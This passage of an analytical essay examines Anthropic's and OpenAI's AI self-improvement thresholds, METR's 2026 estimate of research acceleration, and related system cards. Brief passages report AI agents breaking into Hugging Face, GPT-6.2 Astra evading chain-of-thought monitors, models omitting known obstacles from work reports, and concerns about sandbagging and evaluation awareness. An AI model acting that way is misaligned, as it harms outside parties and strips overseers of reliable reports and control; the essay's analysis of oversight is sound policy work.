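None of these measurements is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, and Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. They disagreed more about how to describe a close call to the public than about the numbers.

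Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup of 2025, but it believed that its models had since become a key factor in keeping up the faster pace. This explanation differs from the one it gave for Mythos Preview, and it brought the company much closer to its trigger.

### The September system cards

On September 1 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which is the same model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) again rated the risk from automated research as low, for two reasons. Anthropic judged that the model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers", which concerns what the model could do. It also judged the model's ability to accelerate research inside the company to be "in line with current trends", which concerns the pace of progress.

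The comparison with the recent trend is weak reassurance because Anthropic's trigger does not use that trend as a baseline. If the trend is getting steeper, a model can match it and still bring the company closer to the threshold.

METR's (2026) external assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI research capabilities. METR also had ten business days of access for a few tests of its own, such as an open-ended research task and a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.

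Later in September, Anthropic began to give higher estimates of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls an estimate of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in a card for a Haiku model, from Anthropic's line of smaller models. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) By then, an outside team was already working inside the company, with access to data that the cards did not include.

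### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, studying how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis. Anthropic also shared forecasts of how a future model would score, but METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

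METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The range of 1.3 to 3 that often accompanies this figure is a judgment, though some summaries present it as a statistical confidence interval. METR wrote that it would not be surprised by a true value near either end.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of a little over 15. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

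When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look steeper than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The method also depends on a point gained in 2026 representing as much progress as a point gained in 2024, which nobody can check directly. The scale combines tests that have clear right answers, so it may not reflect progress on messier work.

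Including unreleased models changes the results substantially. Adding the recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz acknowledges that, with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped when it introduced the Mythos line and otherwise rose at the old pace. The unreleased models make that argument harder to defend.

METR guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration was due to AI, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

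Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including, according to Cotra, its reasons for believing that AI is the main cause. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, and it could share its highest-level conclusions freely. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the disagreement.

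### Two years in one, compared with what?

A ratio of 1.9 over twelve months means that one year brought as much progress as 1.9 years did earlier, which is close to Anthropic's "two years in one". Whether that meets the trigger depends on the baseline, and METR's baseline doesn't exactly match any of Anthropic's.

Anthropic's 2025 wording and version 3.0 both used the average pace from 2018 to early 2024 as the baseline. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, about when that baseline period ends, so converting METR's result to Anthropic's baseline requires knowing how the pace in the two periods compares. If progress from March 2024 to October 2025 was already 1.3 times as fast as the 2018 to early 2024 average (an invented figure), then 1.9 times the later pace is about 2.5 times the earlier one, well over the threshold. If progress had instead slowed to 0.8 times the earlier average,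 the result would be about 1.5 times.

The current wording requires double the rate expected without AI, and METR's estimate of 80 percent helps here. Let the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 be 1, so that the current pace is 2. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, and

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) likewise read METR's figures as a speedup of about 1.7 from AI, which is short of 2. For AI's speedup to reach 2 with the same 80 percent share, the overall pace would have to be about 2.7 times the old pace, because other causes would then have raised the pace without AI to about 1.33 times. An overall figure of 2.7 is within the range that would not surprise METR, but well above its central estimate.

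Version 3.4 also requires progress at double the fastest extended pace from before AI contributed much. If that earlier pace is the average from March 2024 to October 2025, METR's overall estimate of 2 is at the required level and the AECI ratio of 1.9 is just below it. But if the faster progress of late 2025 came mostly from causes other than AI and lasted for three model generations, it could count as the fastest extended pace, and the required level would be higher.

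This explains why Cotra could conclude that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra summarizes the trigger as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plus a plausible case that AI is the cause. METR's estimates meet both conditions. The same estimates fall short only if one also compares progress with a world without AI and subtracts the fifth of the acceleration that METR attributes to causes other than AI.

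### Disagreement over METR's estimate

In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph without its trend lines and proposed another explanation for the measured acceleration. Anthropic's largest models used to be in the Opus line and are now in the Mythos line. A jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, fits the points quite well. If so, some of the acceleration came from a one-time change that may not repeat. dprkay accepts that METR's analysis is evidence against a jump alone, and expects that internal use of Mythos has moderately accelerated research.

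Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, drew a more alarming conclusion from it. If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Capabilities grow through training compute and better methods, and AI researchers mainly improve the methods. If methods normally account for half of all growth and compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they account for two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

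If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, the square-root relation from the earlier calculation means that speeding up progress in methods by 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times the labor. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and the number of human researchers grows only at its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the pace. Cotra roughly estimates that a gain of 10 times is needed today, and Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times.

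The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra says that substantially more or less than 10 is plausible, and METR had criticized self-reports of this kind in May. Still, the estimate shows that AI would have to help researchers a great deal to have doubled progress. Redwood Research had found even a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview hard to believe, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Either AI became much more useful to researchers within months, or it causes less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

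Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, changed their forecasts in response to the estimate. They calculate that a speedup of 1.7 from AI is five months ahead of that scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform the best human AI researchers before 2029. They all now expect this to happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress.

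### The declaration of November 10

On November 10, four days after Cotra's essay, Anthropic told securities regulators that it had met the threshold. It had moved toward that position over successive versions of the prospectus for its share offering. On October 26 it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2 it added that this had happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the November 10 version it removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current models as exceeding the threshold, according to Zinner, and explained that its determination was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

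The day before, Anthropic had published the system card for Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2. In the card, Anthropic said it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026) had examined an early version in September and found that it did substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

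In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Anthropic's decision that the threshold had not been crossed, because METR had just estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as gathering a great deal of data on each new model and then deciding largely by feel whether it has crossed a threshold.

Strictly speaking, the decisions of November 9 and November 10 are compatible. Mythos 5.2 apparently cannot replace Anthropic's researchers, which is a question about a single model. The rate of progress is a property of the company's whole series of models, including unreleased ones, so it makes less sense to ask whether one model has doubled it. A reader who saw only the system card would have learned that the newest model was below the threshold, and could easily have concluded that Anthropic was too.

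The declaration also depends on the projection clause, because Anthropic contrasted its expectations with "what we have observed from current models" and did not declare that it had observed a doubling. METR's figures make the expectation reasonable. If progress is already close to twice its old pace and AI's contribution is growing, a company that looks a few months ahead may well expect to pass a factor of 2. If the threshold counted only acceleration that had already happened, Anthropic could have waited for more data. Version 3.0 would have required it to decide whether one of its models "could compress" two years of progress into one, regardless of what it expected from the next model.

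Anthropic wrote in the same filing that it was still assessing the underlying data. By November 12, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had promised to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration.

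## OpenAI's wording: an impact test at High and two alternative tests at Critical

OpenAI has published two versions of its self-improvement trigger, in December 2023 and April 2025. The 2023 version depended only on what a model could do. In the current version, the High level depends on a model's "impact", which could mean the effect it has already had on OpenAI's research or the effect it would have if people used it. A model can reach the Critical level either through its ability or by causing an acceleration that lasts several months.

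| | December 2023, "model autonomy" | April 2025, "AI self-improvement" |
|---|---|---|
| High | Can do open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in production code | Impact equal to giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| What High requires | Tighter security, and no release until safeguards lower the risk to Medium | Tighter security |
| Critical | Can do AI research fully autonomously, or replicate, or escape | A superhuman research agent, or a fivefold pace for several months |
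| What Critical requires | No further development until safeguards lower the risk to High | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

### The 2023 version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) put self-improvement in a category called model autonomy, which also covered a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and survive without its developer. OpenAI rated each category Low, Medium, High or Critical, and all four definitions for model autonomy used the verb "can".

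A model reached High if it could carry out open-ended, novel tasks in OpenAI's production code that were a significant step toward self-improvement. OpenAI's example was a code change that trains a new model to be better at editing code. OpenAI set the threshold there because it expected such a model to speed up research immediately, but it did not require a speedup for a model to reach High.

A model reached Critical if it could "conduct AI research fully autonomously", for instance by finding and validating a method that doubles compute efficiency. If compute efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year, as Anthropic estimates, a doubling is about eight months of ordinary progress. OpenAI did not say how quickly the model had to find such a method.

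OpenAI included forecasts in its commitments rather than in the definitions of the levels. It promised to have safeguards ready if it reached "or [was] forecasted to reach" Critical. In one of its example scenarios, staff forecast that a model will become Critical in cybersecurity within six months, and OpenAI stops training it until the safeguards are in place.

In version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI made self-improvement a category of its own. It considered a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities a different danger from a model copying itself, and thought the two needed different tests. Self-replication became a "Research Category", meaning that OpenAI studies it but sets no High or Critical level for it.

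The new wording made the Critical threshold harder to reach. A model that could do AI research on its own at the level of an ordinary researcher would have been Critical in 2023. A model now has to be superhuman or speed up progress fivefold.

### High: an assistant for every researcher

Under version 2, a model is High if its "impact is equivalent to" giving each of OpenAI's researchers "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with their 2024 baseline.

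"Mid-career" and "highly performant" set a higher standard than the entry-level researcher in Anthropic's 2025 policy, but "assistant" lowers it, because an assistant takes direction and the researcher still chooses what to work on. A model could therefore reach High without being able to do anyone's whole job. "Every" suggests a gain across the whole research staff, though OpenAI does not say whether a very large gain for half the staff would be equivalent.

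The sentence contains no number for researchers' output or for the rate of progress. If each assistant adds as much research labor as the researcher supplies, labor doubles and, under the square-root relation used earlier, progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.4. If each assistant adds half as much, the factor is about 1.2. In either case, OpenAI could reach High well before its rate of progress doubled.

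The 2024 baseline is fixed but vague. Researchers already used AI tools in 2024, and OpenAI does not say whether the baseline is their actual output that year or what they could have done without those tools.

### Two readings of "impact"

On a realized reading, a model is High once it has helped OpenAI's researchers as much as those assistants would have. This is the more natural reading of the sentence by itself, because people normally speak of something's impact after it has happened. The comparison with researchers' 2024 baseline also suggests measuring how much has changed. OpenAI's explanation that reaching High "suggests AI self-improvement may be beginning to accelerate" supports this reading too, because a capable model that nobody used would not be a sign of acceleration.

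On a capability reading, a model is High if it would help that much once researchers had it. The rest of the document mostly supports this reading. OpenAI defines the category as the "ability of an AI system to accelerate AI research", and defines capability thresholds as things a system "might be able to" do or help someone do. It also tests models before deployment, when most of their effect on research is still to come.

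The timing of the safeguards also fits the capability reading better. OpenAI wants security controls in place while it is developing a High model. If a model reached High only after its effect had occurred, a thief could steal it before the controls were due.

The present tense in "impact is equivalent" doesn't settle whether the test concerns what a model could do or what it does. In the same table, a model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks" to cyberattacks, and OpenAI clearly doesn't mean to wait until criminals have used a model that way before rating it High. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, uses almost the same phrase for an ability. One of its levels of loss-of-control risk applies to a model whose "impact is broadly equivalent to" that of an expert human on complex tasks, and OpenAI says these levels describe model capabilities.

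The capability reading therefore seems better supported, but OpenAI has not ruled out the realized reading. The difference would matter most for a model that OpenAI barred its staff from using for safety reasons. On the realized reading, that restriction would keep the model below High and so exempt it from the security requirements.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, contains evidence relevant to both readings. By mid-August, coding agents in the research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Running time is a poor measure of useful work, so this does not necessarily mean that each researcher had the equivalent of three assistants. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Use was also uneven. The median researcher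 used over $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern is hard to compare with a highly performant mid-career engineer, although it sounds more junior, because OpenAI defined the intern by the tasks it can do and the engineer by the effect of having one.

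### Critical: the agent or the acceleration

A model is Critical if it is "capable of recursively self improving", which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. It defines this as meeting either of two conditions:

- a leading indicator: "a superhuman research-scientist agent"
- a lagging indicator: the model causes a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months"

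The leading indicator is worded in terms of capability, so an agent that could outperform human research scientists would meet it even if OpenAI never used it. OpenAI does not define "superhuman", which could mean better than a typical research scientist or better than the best one. It also does not say whether the agent has to be better at every part of research, from choosing problems to interpreting results, or only better overall.

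The lagging indicator covers only a speed-up that has already happened, not a projected one. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. A company that kept up a four-week pace would go through about three generations of models before meeting the condition if the pace had to last three months, or about six if it had to last half a year.

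The word "causing" means that the model itself must be responsible, so OpenAI could not meet the lagging indicator simply by buying enough chips to progress five times as fast. This makes the condition more precise than Anthropic's definition of AI R&D-5, but OpenAI still has to separate the effect of AI from everything else. That is already difficult with simpler measurements. In August 2026, experiments per active researcher reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with greater use of its coding agent, Codex, but that its computing power had also grown significantly.

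The "or" means that a model that meets either condition is Critical, so OpenAI can't wait for progress to accelerate before it acts on a superhuman agent. OpenAI read a similar "or" this way in September 2026, when it wrote that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets "either of the following conditions".

Either indicator could come first, although OpenAI calls one leading and the other lagging. A superhuman agent might never produce a fivefold pace if the company lacked the computing power to test its ideas. Thousands of fast agents might produce that pace even if people still chose the research directions and no single agent was a better scientist than the people in charge. OpenAI would then have to treat AI research as fully automated even though people were still doing part of it.

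Forecasts are not part of OpenAI's definition of Critical, although OpenAI writes elsewhere in version 2 that models "forecasted to reach" Critical need additional safeguards during development. A forecast of a fivefold pace would therefore call for those safeguards, but it would not meet the lagging indicator or require a halt.

### Security at High, a halt at Critical

For a model that is High in self-improvement, OpenAI lists only one specific requirement, its High standard of security, which includes strict limits on access to the model, multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring of security logs and independent audits. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 LessWrong commentary, noted that a model that is High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misuse and probably against misalignment, but a model that is High in self-improvement does not.

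In practice the requirement may add little. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none as High in self-improvement. The same security standard already applies in the first two categories, so reaching High in self-improvement would not have required any further type of security control.

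OpenAI also believes that by the time it reaches High, it should have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical. It does not specify how much progress would be enough.

At Critical, OpenAI has to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this would let the company resume once it had written the standard down. But elsewhere in the document, OpenAI requires that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm while it develops a Critical model. OpenAI had not defined a Critical standard in version 2 and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

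A cybersecurity case gives some idea of what a halt might involve. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then required the strictest security for all work with Astra and paused work that did not yet meet the new standard, though some training and evaluation continued. OpenAI had separately paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

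The restrictions on Astra freed up computing power for other models. In the week after August 7, OpenAI's computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the training runs it analyzed, but extra work on other models made up for about 85 percent of the decline. If OpenAI applied a halt for self-improvement only to the model that reached Critical, the rest of its research could continue in much the same way.

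OpenAI then released Astra on September 3. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. The new safeguards included encrypted copies of the model, stricter isolation, monitoring of all its tool use, and alignment tests it had to pass before staff could use it. So a Critical finding can lead to a pause of weeks rather than a lasting stop, if OpenAI judges its safeguards adequate.

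OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. This exception makes more sense for weapons than for self-improvement. Withholding OpenAI's model prevents less harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, but another developer's weaker safeguards do not make OpenAI less likely to lose control of its own system.

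### The critique of the red line

A May 2026 LessWrong post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argued that the Critical threshold applies too late, leaves OpenAI to certify itself and can't be measured. It also called the exception for careless rivals an escape hatch.

On self-certification, the critic compared the categories in the system card for GPT-5.5. Outside organizations, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities, but none had tested self-improvement. Version 2 allows this, because OpenAI promises outside evaluation only if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides, subject to oversight by a board committee.

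OpenAI has since brought in more outsiders. In November it published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This partly answers the complaint about independence, but OpenAI still decides whether a model is High or Critical.

The complaint about measurement is largely right. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent, or say how many months "several" means. These omissions are awkward because measurability is one of OpenAI's own five criteria for giving a risk High and Critical levels.

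The critic went further and suggested that a fivefold acceleration might already be within the margin of error. Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress in pre-training, one of the best-measured trends, has a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the upper bound is about three times the lower. But if researchers measured the pace in two periods with independent errors of that size, a measured fivefold speedup would have an interval of roughly 2.2 to 11. They could be confident that progress had accelerated a great deal, but not that the speedup was fivefold. A few months of data would give a less precise answer.

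### How much progress comes before the halt?

The critic estimated that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the lagging indicator applied. Most of this follows from the wording. If "several months" means six, a fivefold pace brings

0.5 × 5 = 2.5 years

of progress at the 2024 rate. The rest comes from the period in which the pace rises from 1 to 5. If it rises steadily, it averages 3, so a rise lasting two months adds another half year.

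The result depends heavily on assumptions about details that OpenAI doesn't specify. If "several" means three months, the sustained period produces only 1.25 years of progress. If the pace takes a year to rise from 1 to 5, that year alone produces three years of progress, and six months at the full pace raises the total to 5.5 years. The critic also assumed a constant pace of 5 during the sustained period, but expected it to rise quickly to 10 or 20. Three years is therefore a reasonable illustration, but could be too low.

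The estimate applies only if OpenAI has not already found a superhuman research agent. Such an agent would make the model Critical without any of those months having to pass. The critic dismissed this leading indicator because a model that does AI research better than the best humans comes too late to be a useful warning, and because OpenAI gives no test for identifying such a model. These objections don't show that three years of progress would accumulate before the halt.

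In many scenarios the leading indicator would be met first. Under the square-root relation, a fivefold pace takes 25 times the research labor. That much labor would probably be available only if AI could already do most research at least as well as people. If so, OpenAI should have declared the model Critical before the fivefold pace began.

The critic's larger worry still holds, because AI can speed up research long before it is superhuman, as it apparently has at Anthropic. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI progressed at double the 2024 rate throughout those 18 months, it would make three years' worth of progress. No model would have to count as Critical in that time, because a doubled pace falls short of the lagging indicator and the agent might not yet be superhuman.

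OpenAI's High level is supposed to cover this period, but it adds specific requirements only for security. A halt also has to be worth the disruption, which is a reason to set Critical higher than a threshold that only calls for more testing or reporting. The gap between High and Critical is easier to criticize than the factor of five, because OpenAI has no intermediate level at which faster research would require better oversight of the research itself.

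The critic instead proposed a halt once METR's 50 percent time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passed two months. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A good researcher working without AI might need roughly two months to produce a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The critic hoped that, at the rate of improvement in May, this threshold would leave about two years to prepare.

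This would be a capability wording with a number that outsiders could check. But it would make a proxy evaluation the threshold, and METR's tasks were already too easy in June to set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities. Measuring a two-month horizon would require many tasks that are much longer, and people would have to spend months on each one to establish how long it takes.

### Have the words changed since 2025?

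OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It did not replace the trigger in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* treats self-improvement as one possible source of loss of control rather than as a separate category.

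Its highest level for loss of control resembles the leading indicator but is stricter. A model has to be better than the most expert humans at most complex projects, and stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out attempts to evade human control. A superhuman researcher that is easy to monitor would be Critical under the Preparedness Framework but would not reach this level. OpenAI adds that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so, a precaution that the text of version 2 does not require.

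In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Most of the framework dates to 2023, but OpenAI wrote both self-improvement levels in April 2025. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment, but gave no new wording for self-improvement. In September, it still used the Critical conditions from version 2 to assess Astra's cyber capabilities.

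## How OpenAI has applied its self-improvement levels to GPT models

OpenAI rated every GPT model it released before November 17, 2026 below High in self-improvement. That day it released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model at High, along with GPT-6.2 Sol, which it rated below High. The framework defines High by a model's impact on the work of OpenAI's researchers, but the company has based its ratings mainly on tests of what a model can do. It also publishes figures on how much its researchers use AI agents, which give some idea of whether the impact came before or after the test results.

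| Date | Model | Self-improvement | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Below High | Below High |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Below High | High |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Below High | Critical |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Below High | Critical |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Critical |

### From an assistant's impact to an engineer's ability

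When OpenAI released GPT-5, it tested the model for self-improvement on tasks like those its own staff do. These included reproducing code changes that OpenAI engineers had made, entering machine-learning competitions, replicating published AI papers, and diagnosing real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. OpenAI can run all of these tests on a model before anyone uses it for research.

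OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 reportedly describes High as the level of a performant mid-career research engineer. The framework's wording is similar, but it requires the model's impact to equal that of giving every researcher such an engineer as an assistant. To apply it, OpenAI has to compare research done with the model to its research in 2024, whereas the system card's description only requires comparing the model with a person.

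The two comparisons can lead to different classifications. Suppose a model is excellent at finding bugs but can't set up an experiment. It doesn't match a mid-career engineer, but if researchers spend a third of their time on bugs, it might save them as much time as an assistant would, so it could be High under the framework and below High under the shorter description. A model that matches the engineer in every respect but is too slow or too restricted for daily use would be classified the opposite way, at least if "impact" means an effect that has already occurred.

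The shorter description is easier to apply before a release, when OpenAI has little or no record of a model's effect. It also fits the framework, which defines the category as an ability to accelerate research. But it leaves out the 2024 baseline and the requirement that every researcher see the gain, so a rating based on it does not show whether OpenAI's research has changed.

### Debugging, kernels and small training runs

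Since GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI has reportedly used a suite with five kinds of task:

- debugging 41 real bugs from its own research
- writing kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip
- pretraining a small model, which means running the main stage of training on a small scale
- post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves
- machine-learning competitions

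All five evaluations are closer to AI research than ordinary programming tests are, but they cover only part of it. OpenAI classifies its own agents' work using Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the experiments, analyzing the results, and communicating them. The suite mostly covers building and running, with some analysis in the debugging tasks. That is reasonable for a threshold about an assistant, since the researcher still decides what to work on, but it would be a poor choice for the Critical level, where the model has to be a superhuman research scientist.

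In July 2026, OpenAI found that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, came closer. It reportedly scored 78.05 percent on the debugging test, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. That is below the score that OpenAI treats as indicating High.

With only 41 bugs, each worth 2.4 percentage points, the score is imprecise. If the bugs were a random sample of those OpenAI's researchers run into, and Astra tried each one once, 32 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 63 to 88 percent. Chance alone could explain why Astra fell short, unless OpenAI set its cutoff above that range.

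The score is only indicative, so OpenAI can also use its judgment to decide the rating. This is sensible with such a small test, since one lucky fix should not change a company's obligations. But it means outsiders can't predict the rating from the score alone.

### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-6.2 Astra as "the first model we are deploying externally that meets the High threshold" for self-improvement. Mowshowitz had expected a High rating given the model's abilities, and credited OpenAI with admitting it rather than dodging. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Astra and Sol differ only in their self-improvement ratings, with both rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biological and chemical risk.

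This split suggests that OpenAI was rating what each model could do. The company released both on the same day, to the same customers, after using both internally, so a company-wide rate of progress could not easily separate them. To separate them by impact, OpenAI would have had to work out how much each had contributed to its researchers' output, which is much harder than comparing test scores.

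The layout of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also suggests that OpenAI treated the pace of progress as background to the rating and not as a criterion. The card separates "Evaluations used to assess High AI Self-Improvement capabilities" from "additional informational assessments". In Mowshowitz's review, OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the sort of evidence a realized threshold would need, comes right after the self-improvement tests. Its position suggests that it belongs with the informational assessments.

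The same card includes separate evaluations for Critical capabilities in biology and cybersecurity, but none for Critical in self-improvement. A High rating in self-improvement does not show how far Astra is from the level at which OpenAI would have to halt development. The usage figures OpenAI published the next day do not show this either, because they do not measure whether an agent is a better scientist than people are.

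Test results may also become less reliable for ruling out a level. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being evaluated, and Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Sandbagging matters little for a model that OpenAI rated High anyway, but it could undermine a rating below High or a future claim that a model is not yet Critical, because both assume the model performed as well as it could.

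### Did an internal model get there first?

The word "externally" in OpenAI's announcement leaves open whether a model it never released reached High earlier. OpenAI does have unreleased models, and on October 6 it published mathematical results from an internal one, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra must have reached High before its release, since OpenAI's staff were already using it. The model therefore had the ability before OpenAI told the public on November 17. The delay matters because a model can speed up AI research as soon as the developer's own researchers start using it.

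OpenAI must have High security controls in place while it is still developing a model at the High level, so a reader who follows only public releases learns about the model weeks or months after the controls were first needed.

### What the rating changed

OpenAI said it had applied "our strongest safeguards yet" to both GPT-6.2 models. Since Sol received these safeguards too, the High rating can't be the main reason for them. As with GPT-5.6, the models' other ratings already required the same security standard. The card's safeguards section includes threat modeling for self-improvement, which means working out how a model's help with AI research could lead to harm.

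OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides the company's precautions into three stages. During research, OpenAI confines models to sandboxes, environments cut off from other systems. Before and during internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. After release, it guards against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. The first two stages matter most for self-improvement, because a model's contribution could escape oversight in OpenAI's own research.

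Monitoring is also where the new models look weakest. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra were both more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. If thousands of agents do this, the researchers who depend on their reports may build on results that nobody has checked. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's extra monitoring and alignment checks as "not nothing" but does not expect them to be enough when it matters most.

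The High rating did not visibly delay the release. Unlike the 2023 version, the current framework requires only tighter security at High, which does not stop paying customers from using the model for AI research. OpenAI strengthened its defenses against unauthorized distillation, in which someone trains another model on Astra's outputs.

### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI has published two sets of figures on AI in its own research, the first on September 6, three days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, and the second on November 18, a day after releasing GPT-6.2. The November figures have grown quickly, and OpenAI groups them into inputs (such as agent use and how researchers spend their time), process (such as research activity and researchers' views on using AI) and outputs (such as code, experiments and index scores).

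| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
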